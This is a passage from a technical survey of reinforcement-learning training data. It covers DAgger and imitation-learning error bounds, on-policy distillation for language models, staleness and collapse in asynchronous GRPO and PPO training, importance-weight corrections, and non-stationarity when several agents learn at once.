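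When every ratio is 1, clipping has no effect and PPO's objective reduces to the plain policy gradient. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in their training logs, where the share of clipped tokens and the KL divergence were exactly zero at all 90 steps. Exact zeros probably mean that the training software computed both probabilities in each ratio. If so, the logs would not show rounding differences between that software and the software that generated the samples.

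### Why the learner's own states matter

The classic argument for collecting data with the current policy comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains only on states that the expert visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can go wrong. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the expert's states. If C is the average total cost of a rollout, then

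C(learner) ≤ C(expert) + T² · ε

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps that a mistake can ruin. For example, suppose T = 100, ε = 0.001, and the learner never recovers from a mistake. It then has about a 10% chance of making a mistake during a rollout and loses 4.9 steps per rollout on average, compared with the bound of 10.

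Now measure ε on the states that the learner itself visits. Let u be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

C(learner) ≤ C(expert) + u · T · ε

To prove this, suppose the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up these changes over all T steps gives the bound. With u = 2, the learner in the example loses at most 0.2 steps. But if mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

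Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the correct action.
3. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

DAgger collects fresh states but also keeps the old ones. It can reuse them because the expert's label for a state, unlike a stored advantage, remains correct whichever policy reached that state.

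DAgger is guaranteed to produce, after roughly uT rounds, at least one policy that satisfies the linear bound up to a constant. In this bound, ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, so some available policy must imitate the expert well on all of them. The expert must also be able to label any state the learner reaches. The proof assumes unlimited rollouts in each round and a strongly convex training loss (bowl-shaped with a single minimum), which neural networks do not have.

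In a kart-racing game, a cloned driver did not improve with more human demonstrations, because nearly all the laps were alike and showed no recoveries. The driver trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its data never showed how to get free. DAgger's benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where a prediction affects the next input only by supplying the previous letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

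### When the expert's states are enough

Later theory narrows the case for DAgger. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can also achieve linear growth if the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which language models normally use, and applies the same rule at every step. The expert must also be deterministic and among the policies the learner can represent.

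The proof treats a whole rollout as one example. With n expert rollouts and N candidate policies, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a rollout is roughly log(N)/n. A departure loses at most T in reward, so the expected loss grows linearly with T. The older analysis used log(N)/n as the error rate at each step, which added another factor of T. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

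This does not contradict the bound of Ross and colleagues, which takes ε as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how small the error becomes with more data. The kart experiment probably did not meet Foster and colleagues' conditions, since its linear controller probably could not reproduce a human driver exactly.

The learner may also lack information that the expert had. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) trained policies to assign patients to physicians. DAgger-style interaction helped mainly when the expert knew in advance which patients would arrive. With experts that did not know the future, one round of imitation already worked well.

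### Fresh states for language models

A language model can likewise learn from a teacher's rollouts or its own. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a stronger model guides it from the states the student reaches. Nie's comparison included the degraded teacher described earlier, reinforcement learning, and a milder round of supervised fine-tuning. All runs started from the same 0.6-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages.

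| Training | Source of states | School mathematics | Truthfulness | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild fine-tuning | fixed dataset | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Extreme fine-tuning | fixed dataset | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Distillation from the mild model | student | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| Distillation from the extreme model | student | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
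| Reinforcement learning | current policy | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

Training on the student's own states clearly helped when the teacher was bad, but otherwise brought no visible advantage. On mathematics, mild fine-tuning on a fixed dataset matched distillation and beat reinforcement learning, and it caused no more forgetting than either. The teacher's signal also mattered a great deal. When the teacher supplied next-token probabilities instead of short continuations, the student's mathematics score fell to 4.0%, even though it was training on its own states.

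Longer tasks leave more room for errors to accumulate. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained models to fix bugs in real software, which takes many turns. At each turn, either the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The student always learned from the action the teacher would have taken. The figures are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

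| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on successful teacher rollouts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Mixed rollouts | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Li and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between student and teacher in states that the 4-billion-parameter student visited. When they fine-tuned the student on teacher rollouts, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With mixed rollouts it stayed near 0.10, as one would expect if the student had learned to handle its own mistakes.

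Mixed rollouts did better than purely fresh ones, especially early on, when a weak student acting alone often reaches states where it makes no progress. But part of the advantage may come from a difference in training loss, because the student imitated complete teacher actions in one method and received scores for its own tokens in the other.

Many of a student's mistakes in on-policy distillation seem to be recoverable. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested the common explanation that distillation fails because the student reaches states where the teacher's guidance is useless. When the teacher took over late in episodes, from the states where it disagreed most with an untrained student, it did better than the student in every environment. Token-by-token scores may therefore fail to convey what the teacher could do.

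### Training without any reuse

Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter agent without reusing any rollouts. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which a program operates simulated everyday apps by writing Python code. There were only 90 training tasks. In each iteration, the agent attempted every task 32 times, and the learner took one gradient step on all 2,880 rollouts. Training ended after 90 iterations.

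Success on 168 test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. With more turns and a longer context at test time, it reached 83.2%, and a single run of the agent scored 86.9%, the highest score on the public leaderboard in February 2026. A similar method raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

Pu and colleagues identify four causes of what they call policy drift. Fresh data remove only one of them, the reuse of rollouts. They retrained the agent several times, leaving out a different remedy each time.

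| Cause of drift | Remedy | Success without it (%) | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated practice on the same tasks narrows the policy | KL penalty for leaving the original model | 72.5 | 0.038 |
| Several updates use the same rollouts | one update per batch | 62.1 | 0.036 |
| Averaging within each rollout first gives tokens in long rollouts less weight | one average over all tokens | 74.1 | 0.140 |
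| Partial credit rewards an imperfect proxy for success | reward only for full success | 77.7 | 0.194 |
| Full method | all four | 79.5 | 0.217 |

The 17.4-point loss from reuse is surprisingly large, because this variant only split each batch in half and took one step on each half. Only the second step used stale data, and fewer than 0.3% of tokens reached the clip limits. As Pu and colleagues acknowledge, splitting the batch also doubled the number of updates and halved the number of rollouts per gradient, so staleness may explain little of the drop. They also ran each variant only once.

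A larger collection of runs suggests that noisy updates contribute to instability. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 of the team's own runs on mathematics problems, counting a run as failed if its entropy fell below 35% of its starting value or rose above 180%. With several updates per batch, 23 of 29 runs failed, compared with 8 of 45 with one update. All 25 single-update runs with 1,024 rollouts per batch were stable, and the eight single-update failures used 256 or 512. The clip is inactive in a single update, so it cannot explain this stability. Li and colleagues attribute it to small steps averaged over many rollouts. The runs also differed in their rewards and starting models.

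Reusing data is less harmful when something limits how much the policy changes. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a method without importance ratios or any such limit was trained to reverse sequences. Its final error rate was 2.0% with one pass over each batch, but 48.3% with four. With four passes, PPO and GRPO were much more stable.

### A fresh batch can mislead

On-policy data match the policy's distribution only on average. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, show how a small batch can move a team's policies in the wrong direction. In the example, two agents each choose A or B, and the table lists agent 1's reward first, then agent 2's.

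| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 12, 12 | 0, 6 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

At first, both agents choose A half the time. On average, an agent earns (12 + 0)/2 = 6 from A and (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from B, so the true gradient points towards A for both. Suppose that, in four plays, agent 1 chooses A, B, A, B while agent 2 chooses B, A, B, A. Every A earns 0 and every B earns 6, so both agents learn to prefer B. They move towards both choosing B, which earns them 2 each, instead of both choosing A, which earns them 12 each.

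Both agents sampled their own actions in exactly the right proportions, and every importance weight is 1. The error is in the combinations of actions. The batch has no case of both agents choosing A, and reweighting cannot add one. That combination is missing from 32% (0.75⁴) of batches of four plays and 1% of batches of 16.

Corrado and Hanna's method, MA-PROPS, uses a central sampler that raises the probability of joint actions that have appeared too rarely. This sampling is off-policy, but it brings the collected batch closer to the on-policy distribution. The success rate rose by 15 percentage points in a grid world, 19 in a boulder-pushing game and 10 in a food-gathering game. Correcting each agent's sampling separately lowered success by 20 points in the grid world, since each agent can take its own actions in the right proportions while some joint actions remain too rare.

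These gains apply to a limited class of problems. In most of the original games, the average gradient itself pointed away from the best outcome, so Corrado and Hanna rescaled some rewards to correct its direction. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes a central sampler hard to train for large teams.

### Rare behaviour and the next step

Fresh rollouts also reproduce the policy's blind spots. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all succeed or all fail. Pu and colleagues give the chance of a mixed group, for n independent attempts with success probability p, as

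1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. At a success rate of 0.1%, even 32 attempts give a 3% chance. The problem returns once the agent has nearly mastered a task, since at a 99% success rate only about 28% of groups of 32 attempts contain a failure.

An AppWorld run with 8 attempts per task reached 63.1% success, compared with 79.5% for a run with 32. The smaller run also had only a quarter as many rollouts in total, so the difference overstates the effect of group size alone. A replay buffer can keep rare successes and examples of old skills that no longer appear in new batches, while strict on-policy training has to sample them again.

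Fresh data also don't limit how far the next update moves the policy. Even on fresh rollouts, the planner could jump from sending 10% of tasks by route B to sending 70% in one large step. PPO's clip would not prevent this, because all the ratios are 1 when the learner computes the gradient. The size of the step depends on the learning rate and on any separate limit or penalty. When Pu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, every batch was fresh, but the policy still lost most of its variety. The size of its gradient reached 47,000 at the last step, compared with 0.014 in the full method.

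### Generation, waiting and risk

The main AppWorld run used 259,200 rollouts for 90 updates and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 2,690 GPU-hours. The average rollout had 42.5 turns, so each update required about 122,000 turns. Making four updates per batch would have required a quarter as many rollouts per update. Training a team can require even more sampling if the developer resamples after each teammate's update.

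Strict on-policy training also leaves hardware idle, waiting for new weights and for the longest rollout in each batch, which must finish before the learner can compute its update. AppWorld rollouts averaged about 11,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. If every rollout had its own processor, all ran at the same speed and one reached the limit, the processors would be busy only about a third of the time. Systems that start queued rollouts as others finish waste less time, and asynchronous training avoids most of the waiting by training on some stale data.

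Another option is to stop long answers early and estimate whether they would have succeeded. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues used a frozen critic to do this, with a limit that cut off about half of the answers. Training took 19% fewer processor-hours than PPO with the same limit, and average accuracy late in training was about a point higher on two mathematics contests. But the method introduced a different mismatch. In runs with a slightly higher limit, the critic initially accepted at most 1 percentage point more answers than the exact checker did, but about 5 points more after 300 steps, because the critic was not updated as the policy changed.

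Collecting fresh rollouts can also cause damage, because it requires running a policy that is still being trained. A kart that falls off a simulated track does no harm, but a real car would have to make the same mistakes before DAgger could train it to recover. Letting the expert drive some of the time reduces this risk but also changes which states appear in the data.

Even simulated environments can break. AppWorld agents run arbitrary code, which can loop forever, exhaust the memory or corrupt the server's state. At first, some fresh rollouts recorded server failures as policy failures, and runs levelled off at about 47% success. After Pu and colleagues isolated the episodes from one another and replaced faulty server processes, comparable runs reached 73–74%.

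## How old rollouts can be before training collapses

To avoid the idle time of strict on-policy training, asynchronous systems run generation and learning at the same time on separate processors:

1. Generators write answers with the latest weights they have received and put finished answers in a queue.
2. As soon as the queue holds enough answers for a batch, the trainer takes them and updates the model.
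3. After every update, or every few updates, the trainer sends its new weights to the generators.

Each update makes every waiting or half-finished answer one update older. A developer therefore has to decide how much staleness to accept in exchange for speed.

### Generation without waiting

In AReaL, a widely used asynchronous system, the generators never pause for the trainer. *AREAL* (Fu et al., 2025) reports training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, with equal or better final performance. The system limits how far generation can run ahead of training and fills batches with the oldest rollouts first so that they do not age further.

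*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) describes learning speed as the reward gained per rollout multiplied by the number of rollouts per second. A GPU is efficient only when it generates many rollouts in parallel, so adding GPUs to a small on-policy batch soon stops helping. The conventional solution is to generate enough rollouts for G updates at once. The lag, meaning how many updates old the rollouts are, then rises from 0 at the first update to G − 1 at the last. If G is too large, the model learns less from each rollout.

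PipelineRL sends new weights to the generators after every update, even in the middle of an answer. Each generator pauses briefly, loads the weights and continues the same text, so the beginning of a long answer comes from older weights than its end. The largest lag, in updates, is the longest generation time divided by the time for one update, rounded up. If the longest answer takes 300 seconds and each update takes 20, the first tokens of that answer are 15 updates old when it is complete.

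On 128 GPUs, a 7-billion-parameter model learned mathematics about twice as fast with PipelineRL as with conventional training at G = 32. Conventional training diverged at G = 64. PipelineRL's maximum lag was larger than in any conventional run, but its effective sample size was similar to that of conventional training at G = 8, presumably because most tokens were much fresher than the oldest ones. The twofold speedup is partly an estimate, because Piché and colleagues simulated the conventional runs inside PipelineRL and estimated their speed from smaller measurements.

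*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested PipelineRL with lags of 4 and 8 updates and found that both worked equally well. PipelineRL also improved faster than the conventional scheme and had a higher projected performance ceiling.

### Measuring the age of a rollout

When several versions of a model each generate part of an answer, its tokens differ in age. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) record the version that generated each token and average the tokens' lag behind the trainer's version. They split this average into generation staleness, which builds up until the answer is complete, and waiting staleness, which builds up while it is in the queue. Suppose version 10 generated half of an answer's tokens, version 12 generated the rest, and the trainer used the answer at version 17. The generation staleness is (2 + 0)/2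 = 1 and the waiting staleness is 17 − 12 = 5, for a total of 6.

When the generators outpace the trainer, the queue grows and the answers in it get older, but training doesn't get any faster. A method called PACE avoids some of this waiting by discarding the surplus. With 120 answers waiting and a target of 90, for example, it aims to discard a quarter. Discarding the oldest answers would remove too many long ones, which often belong to harder problems. PACE therefore counts all the staleness an answer gains while waiting, but discounts the staleness it gains during generation if the updated model still gives the beginning of the answer nearly the same probability.

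On six GPUs, an update took 26 seconds with plain asynchronous training, 28 with PACE and 97 with synchronous training. However, plain asynchronous training produced less accurate models. At its best checkpoint within 300 updates, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with plain asynchronous training, 41.3% with PACE and 41.1% with synchronous training. For a 4-billion-parameter model that could run code, the corresponding scores were 29.2%, 47.9% and 45.1%.

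In a separate test, allowing older rollouts slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of 8 updates. This seems to conflict with the equal results for PipelineRL at 4 and 8. The two experiments differed in many ways, but such limits also don't transfer well in general, because lag measures the number of updates since a rollout and not their size.

### Crossing lag with the learning rate

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the lag and the learning rate η. Their generators received new weights every S updates, so the lag rose from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to 0. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition problems. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems. They used ordinary GRPO, with a learning rate held constant within each run and no correction for staleness beyond the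 usual clip.

A run counted as collapsed when its average training reward dropped suddenly and severely. The table gives the update at which each collapse appeared. The results were identical for the two model sizes.

| Updates between synchronisations (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

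Every stable run in the table has S × η of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every collapsing run has at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Song and colleagues narrowed this gap with longer runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32. The model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing at four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, which raises the largest stable product to 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate. The product is the learning rate summed over the updates between two synchronisations, so limiting it roughly limits how far the trainer can move before the generators receive its new weights.

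Among the runs that collapsed, the interval had no visible effect on the timing. Each Llama run failed when its cumulative learning rate, the number of updates times η, reached about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. At S = 32, reducing η from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Unstable runs can improve at first, so a developer who stopped at update 300 might have judged the lower rate safe.

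Qwen3-8B, trained on different problems with S = 16, collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320 with the three higher learning rates. Each collapse came at a cumulative learning rate of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the Llama figure. At η = 10⁻⁷, training remained stable for about 800 updates. The experiment used only one interval, so it cannot show whether Qwen's budget is also independent of S.

Song and colleagues ran most settings with only one random seed, but they repeated the S = 32 runs of the 3-billion-parameter model with three. At each learning rate, all three collapsed at the same synchronisation, so those results are unlikely to be due to chance. The collapse times are less precise than the table suggests, because a collapse becomes visible only when the generators receive new weights. At S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶, the collapse could have happened at any of the first 32 updates. If all the Llama runs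 share one budget, the data place it between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

These numbers do not carry over to other set-ups. The conventional run of Piché and colleagues, with G = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, was stable for 1,000 updates, even though the product of G and the learning rate, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, was ten times the level at which Llama runs collapsed. That run used a different model and capped importance weights at 5. With COPC, which corrects advantages as well as weights, Hu and colleagues still saw gains at a lag of 64 updates and trained 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

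### A drift that feeds itself

Song and colleagues explain both patterns with a feedback loop. Old data bias the gradient, and they prove that, under some smoothness conditions, this bias is at most a constant times the lag times η. The bias returns to zero at each synchronisation. If the bias points in the direction the weights have just moved, it pushes them further that way, which increases the bias. In their model, this push outlasts the random noise in the gradients only if the average lag times η exceeds a threshold, which gives the stability boundary.

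The timing of the collapse comes from how the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients. Beyond some point, larger gradients no longer move the weights faster, so the weights drift at a roughly constant speed v per unit of learning rate. If training collapses once the weights are a distance R from where they started, it collapses when the cumulative learning rate reaches R/v, whatever the interval.

GRPO can produce such a push because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. With 0/1 rewards and a large group, the divisor is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the success rate. Suppose the success rate on a problem has risen from 10% to 20% since the generators last received weights. Fresh data would give a divisor of 0.4, but the old data give 0.3, so the push towards correct answers is a third too strong. Above 50% the effect reverses, and in a simplified version of GRPO it disappears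 for groups of two or three answers.

The feedback remains an assumption, because Song and colleagues did not measure whether the bias pointed along the drift or whether the weights moved at a constant speed. Their model also assumes that the drift persists across synchronisations, so it cannot explain the run at S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶, where the first new weights sent to the generators had already collapsed.

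In the arithmetic-puzzle experiments described earlier, Li and colleagues measured this loop more directly. They kept the generators at their initial weights and compared the trainer's gradient with an on-policy one. The error grew in proportion to the distance the trainer had moved, reaching 2.5 times the normal gradient noise by step 40. Runs at half the learning rate followed the same curve when the size of the accumulated update was plotted against the cumulative learning rate. These results support the loop, but not the exact collapse law, because the runs used a simpler optimiser and a partial correction for the mismatch.

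### When a few rollouts dominate

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens just before training collapses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with data up to 10 updates old, weighting each answer by the product of its token ratios, capped at 8. The effective sample size fell first. Then the KL divergence between generator and trainer shot up, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply. A smaller model showed the same pattern on school mathematics.

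If the effective sample size of a batch of 512 answers falls to 5, the update becomes about as noisy as one from 5 fresh answers but still uses the learning rate chosen for 512.

Huang and colleagues tested whether clipping or masking could prevent collapse. Clipping caps large weights, while masking drops the samples that have them. They applied each to token ratios, whole-answer ratios and geometric means, with limits of 2 and 8, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a lag of up to 12. None reliably prevented collapse, though clipping whole-answer ratios at 8 delayed it the longest. Masking by whole-answer ratios discarded nearly all the answers, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. The test was unusually harsh because it ran on an older type of GPU that can enlarge the rounding differences between generator and trainer.

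Their own method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), keeps the whole-answer clip at 8 and adds two components. The first reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls:

η_effective = η · √(ρ / ρ_on-policy)

Here ρ is the effective sample size, computed from the unclipped weights, divided by the batch size. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.25, the learning rate halves.

The second component changes the baseline, the number that the learner subtracts from every reward. A constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged but affects its noise. VCPO uses the value that minimises the variance:

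b = Σ w² · ‖g‖² · R / Σ w² · ‖g‖²

In this formula, w is an answer's weight, R its reward and ‖g‖ the size of its gradient. Suppose one answer has weight 3 and reward 1, another has weight 1 and reward 0, and their gradients are equally large. With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the first answer's coefficient is 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. The new baseline is 9/10, which reduces that coefficient to 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3. Computing the new baseline adds about 19% to the time per step.

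| Task | Training | Accuracy (%) | Updates | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic puzzles | synchronous | 38.4 | 400 | 143.2 |
| | VCPO, lag up to 10 | 41.9 | 400 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | synchronous | 72.0 | 400 | 134.4 |
| | VCPO, lag up to 10 | 71.6 | 400 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 with tools | synchronous | 26.7 | 300 | 420.2 |
| | VCPO, lag up to 2 | 27.8 | 220 | 168.9 |

Huang and colleagues describe the last result as a 2.5-fold speedup. About 1.8 of that comes from faster updates and the rest from stopping after fewer of them. VCPO also stayed stable at a lag of 128 updates, but the speed gains levelled off by a lag of 10.

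Simpler remedies did worse. A fixed learning rate ten times lower improved stability but slowed learning and reduced final accuracy. A small KL penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent collapse and lowered peak accuracy.

### Rounding and lag in one weight

A token's importance weight combines staleness with the rounding differences described earlier. Suppose the generator recorded a probability of 0.20 for a token, the training software gives 0.25 with the same network weights, and the updated model gives 0.28. The total weight is

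0.28/0.20 = (0.25/0.20) × (0.28/0.25) = 1.25 × 1.12 = 1.40

Only the factor 1.12 comes from learning. If the token has a positive advantage, PPO clipping at 1.2 on the total weight would stop its gradient, even though the updates have raised its probability by only 12%.

The best correction depends on which mismatch dominates. Li and colleagues compared several corrections on a 0.6-billion-parameter model after 40 steps, with the same 8-bit and stale generators as before. The table gives accuracy in percent. The untrained model scored 8.2%, and on-policy training reached 46.5%.

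| Correction | 8-bit generator | Stale generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Importance weights capped at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

When tokens are sampled from the trainer's own distribution, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero after any prefix. With a mismatched generator they do not, so even an advantage that is the same for every possible token changes the weights. Score centring removes this effect by subtracting the average gradient under the generator's distribution. This was enough for the nearly constant rounding error, but not for a lag that kept growing.

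The denominator of the ratio also matters. Some PPO implementations compute it with the trainer's model from just before the batch, instead of the model that generated the answers. The ratios then start at 1 however old the data are, so the clip cannot limit the effect of staleness. Li and colleagues' PPO run with this denominator ended at 0% accuracy with the stale generator.

### When the old probabilities are gone

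Separating the two factors requires the middle number in the example, the 0.25 that the training software would give with the old network weights. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* that asynchronous systems often lose this number. By the time an answer arrives, the trainer has updated the network and may have discarded the version that produced the answer. The trainer can still compute the total weight from the generator's log, but not how much of it comes from rounding and how much from lag.

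Some systems estimate the missing probability by interpolating between the generator's recorded probability and the current one. If r is the total weight, interpolation on a logarithmic scale with weight α on the recorded probability splits it into r^(1−α) and r^α. With r = 1.40 and α = ½, both factors are 1.18, whatever their true values were. Limiting them separately therefore only puts two limits on r. This is a problem because the factor from rounding needs a tight limit on both sides of 1, while the factor from staleness needs a limit that depends on the sign of the advantage.

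Guan and colleagues describe three ways to obtain the exact number:

- The system can save old versions and reload them. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this took 76 GB of ordinary memory and 150 seconds of extra time.
- A separate copy of the model can compute the old probabilities while the trainer works. This shortened the process by 7% with one division of the GPUs and lengthened it by 7% with another.
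- The system can interrupt generation before each update and compute the probabilities while the old version is still loaded, which stalls the generators.

A moving average of the trainer's recent weights gives an approximation that needs fewer resources. If rollouts can be up to W updates old, each update multiplies the influence of past weights by about W/(W + 2). For W = 3 this factor is 0.6, which centres the average 1.5 updates in the past, in the middle of the window. The method resets the average to the current weights when fewer than 90% of tokens pass the limits. For the larger model, the method needed 15 GB and 34 seconds.

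Guan and colleagues tested the options on agents for customer service and other everyday tasks, with a lag of at most three versions. The figures are average success rates across five groups of tasks.

| Source of the old probabilities | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A later version of the model | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| Interpolation | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Moving average | 42.6 | 46.9 |
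| Exact version | 44.2 | 47.8 |

The moving average recovered well over half of the exact version's benefit on both models. This test interpolated the probabilities themselves, which gained little over using a later version.

### Which signals give warning

Reward is a poor early warning because it can keep rising until shortly before a collapse. Song and colleagues also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between consecutive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. At the two highest learning rates, alignment stayed high during much of each collapsing run. But at S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, it fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse at update 320. The rise may have come late because the noisiest parts of the network dominate the cosine and hide a steady drift elsewhere. Stable runs can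 also show high alignment early on, while their reward is improving.

KL divergence directly measures the gap between generator and trainer, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments it rose only after the effective sample size had fallen. When developers compute it on stored rollouts, it compares the two models only on prefixes that the old generator wrote, so it can miss failures in states that only the new model reaches. Li and colleagues observed collapses that this measure did not detect.

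The effective sample size gave the earliest warning in Huang and colleagues' runs, but it does not always leave time to react. In Li and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale generator, the effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11. At the same step, the model began to differ from on-policy models by more than they differed from one another, and by step 30 the difference was 152 times the variation among on-policy models. A calculation from the average lag, assuming normally distributed log-ratios, would have predicted the crossing three steps late, at step 14, because the real ratios had more extreme values.

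The threshold of one half does not apply to every version of the effective sample size. Li and colleagues computed it from token ratios, whereas Huang and colleagues used whole-answer ratios, which vary much more. In their tool-use experiment, the value was only 0.55 even with on-policy data, which is why VCPO compares each batch with an on-policy reference.

Li and colleagues also used the effective sample size of the lag ratios to decide when to synchronise. Their method clips the lag factor, centres the rounding error, and sends new weights to the generators whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the extra synchronisations prevented collapses that still occurred with clipping alone.

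## When several agents or levels learn at once

When only one agent is learning, its old rollouts still show accurately how the environment responds to an action. With several learners, old rollouts can become inaccurate, because an agent's teammates are part of its environment and their updates change the transitions and rewards that follow its actions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this effect, known as non-stationarity, in which an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same.

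Take a game in which two agents each choose A or B and share one reward.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 6 |

Suppose agent 1 gets a reward of 10 if both agents play A, 6 if both play B, and 0 otherwise. At first, agent 2 plays A 80% of the time, so for agent 1, A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average and B is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. After an update, agent 2 plays A only 20% of the time, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 4.8. Agent 2's update has changed agent 1's best action from A to B. If agent 1 learns from a buffer with equal numbers of old and new plays of each action, it estimates 5 for A and 3 for B and wrongly picks A.

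The old data misrepresent what happens when agent 1 plays A, so the problem goes beyond a wrong mix of states. Even one-step Q-learning now needs importance weights, because the environment alone no longer determines the reward for a given state and action. Weighting by agent 1's own action ratios does not correct the error, because those ratios are all 1.

When agents act in sequence, whether old results stay accurate depends on which agent is updated. The planner's update left the solver's old results on each route accurate, but an update to the solver would make the planner's old results inaccurate.

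A central learner that stores both agents' actions avoids the problem in the matrix game, because the reward for both playing A is always 10. But ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. Each agent may also have to act on its own partial view of the state.

### Weighting by the teammates' actions

Early deep-learning systems for teams used short buffers or no replay at all. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two ways to keep a long one. They start from the value of an agent's action a when its teammates' policies are fixed:

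Q(s, a) = Σ π_others(u|s) · [r(s, a, u) + γ · (average over next states s′ of the largest Q(s′, a′))]

The sum runs over the teammates' joint actions u. When the teammates learn, the only part of the environment's response that changes is π_others, so the ratio

w = π_others(u|s) now / π_others(u|s) at collection

corrects a stored transition. The learner multiplies the transition's squared prediction error by w. This requires the buffer to hold the probability of the teammates' actions at the time of collection.

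In the matrix game, the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 when agent 2 played A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 when it played B. Applied to the old data alone, these weights give the correct values, 0.8 × 1/4 × 10 = 2 for A and 0.2 × 4 × 6 = 4.8 for B. The effective sample size is 31% of the actual size. When agents see only part of the state, the weights are approximate because the teammates' earlier observations also depend on their policies.

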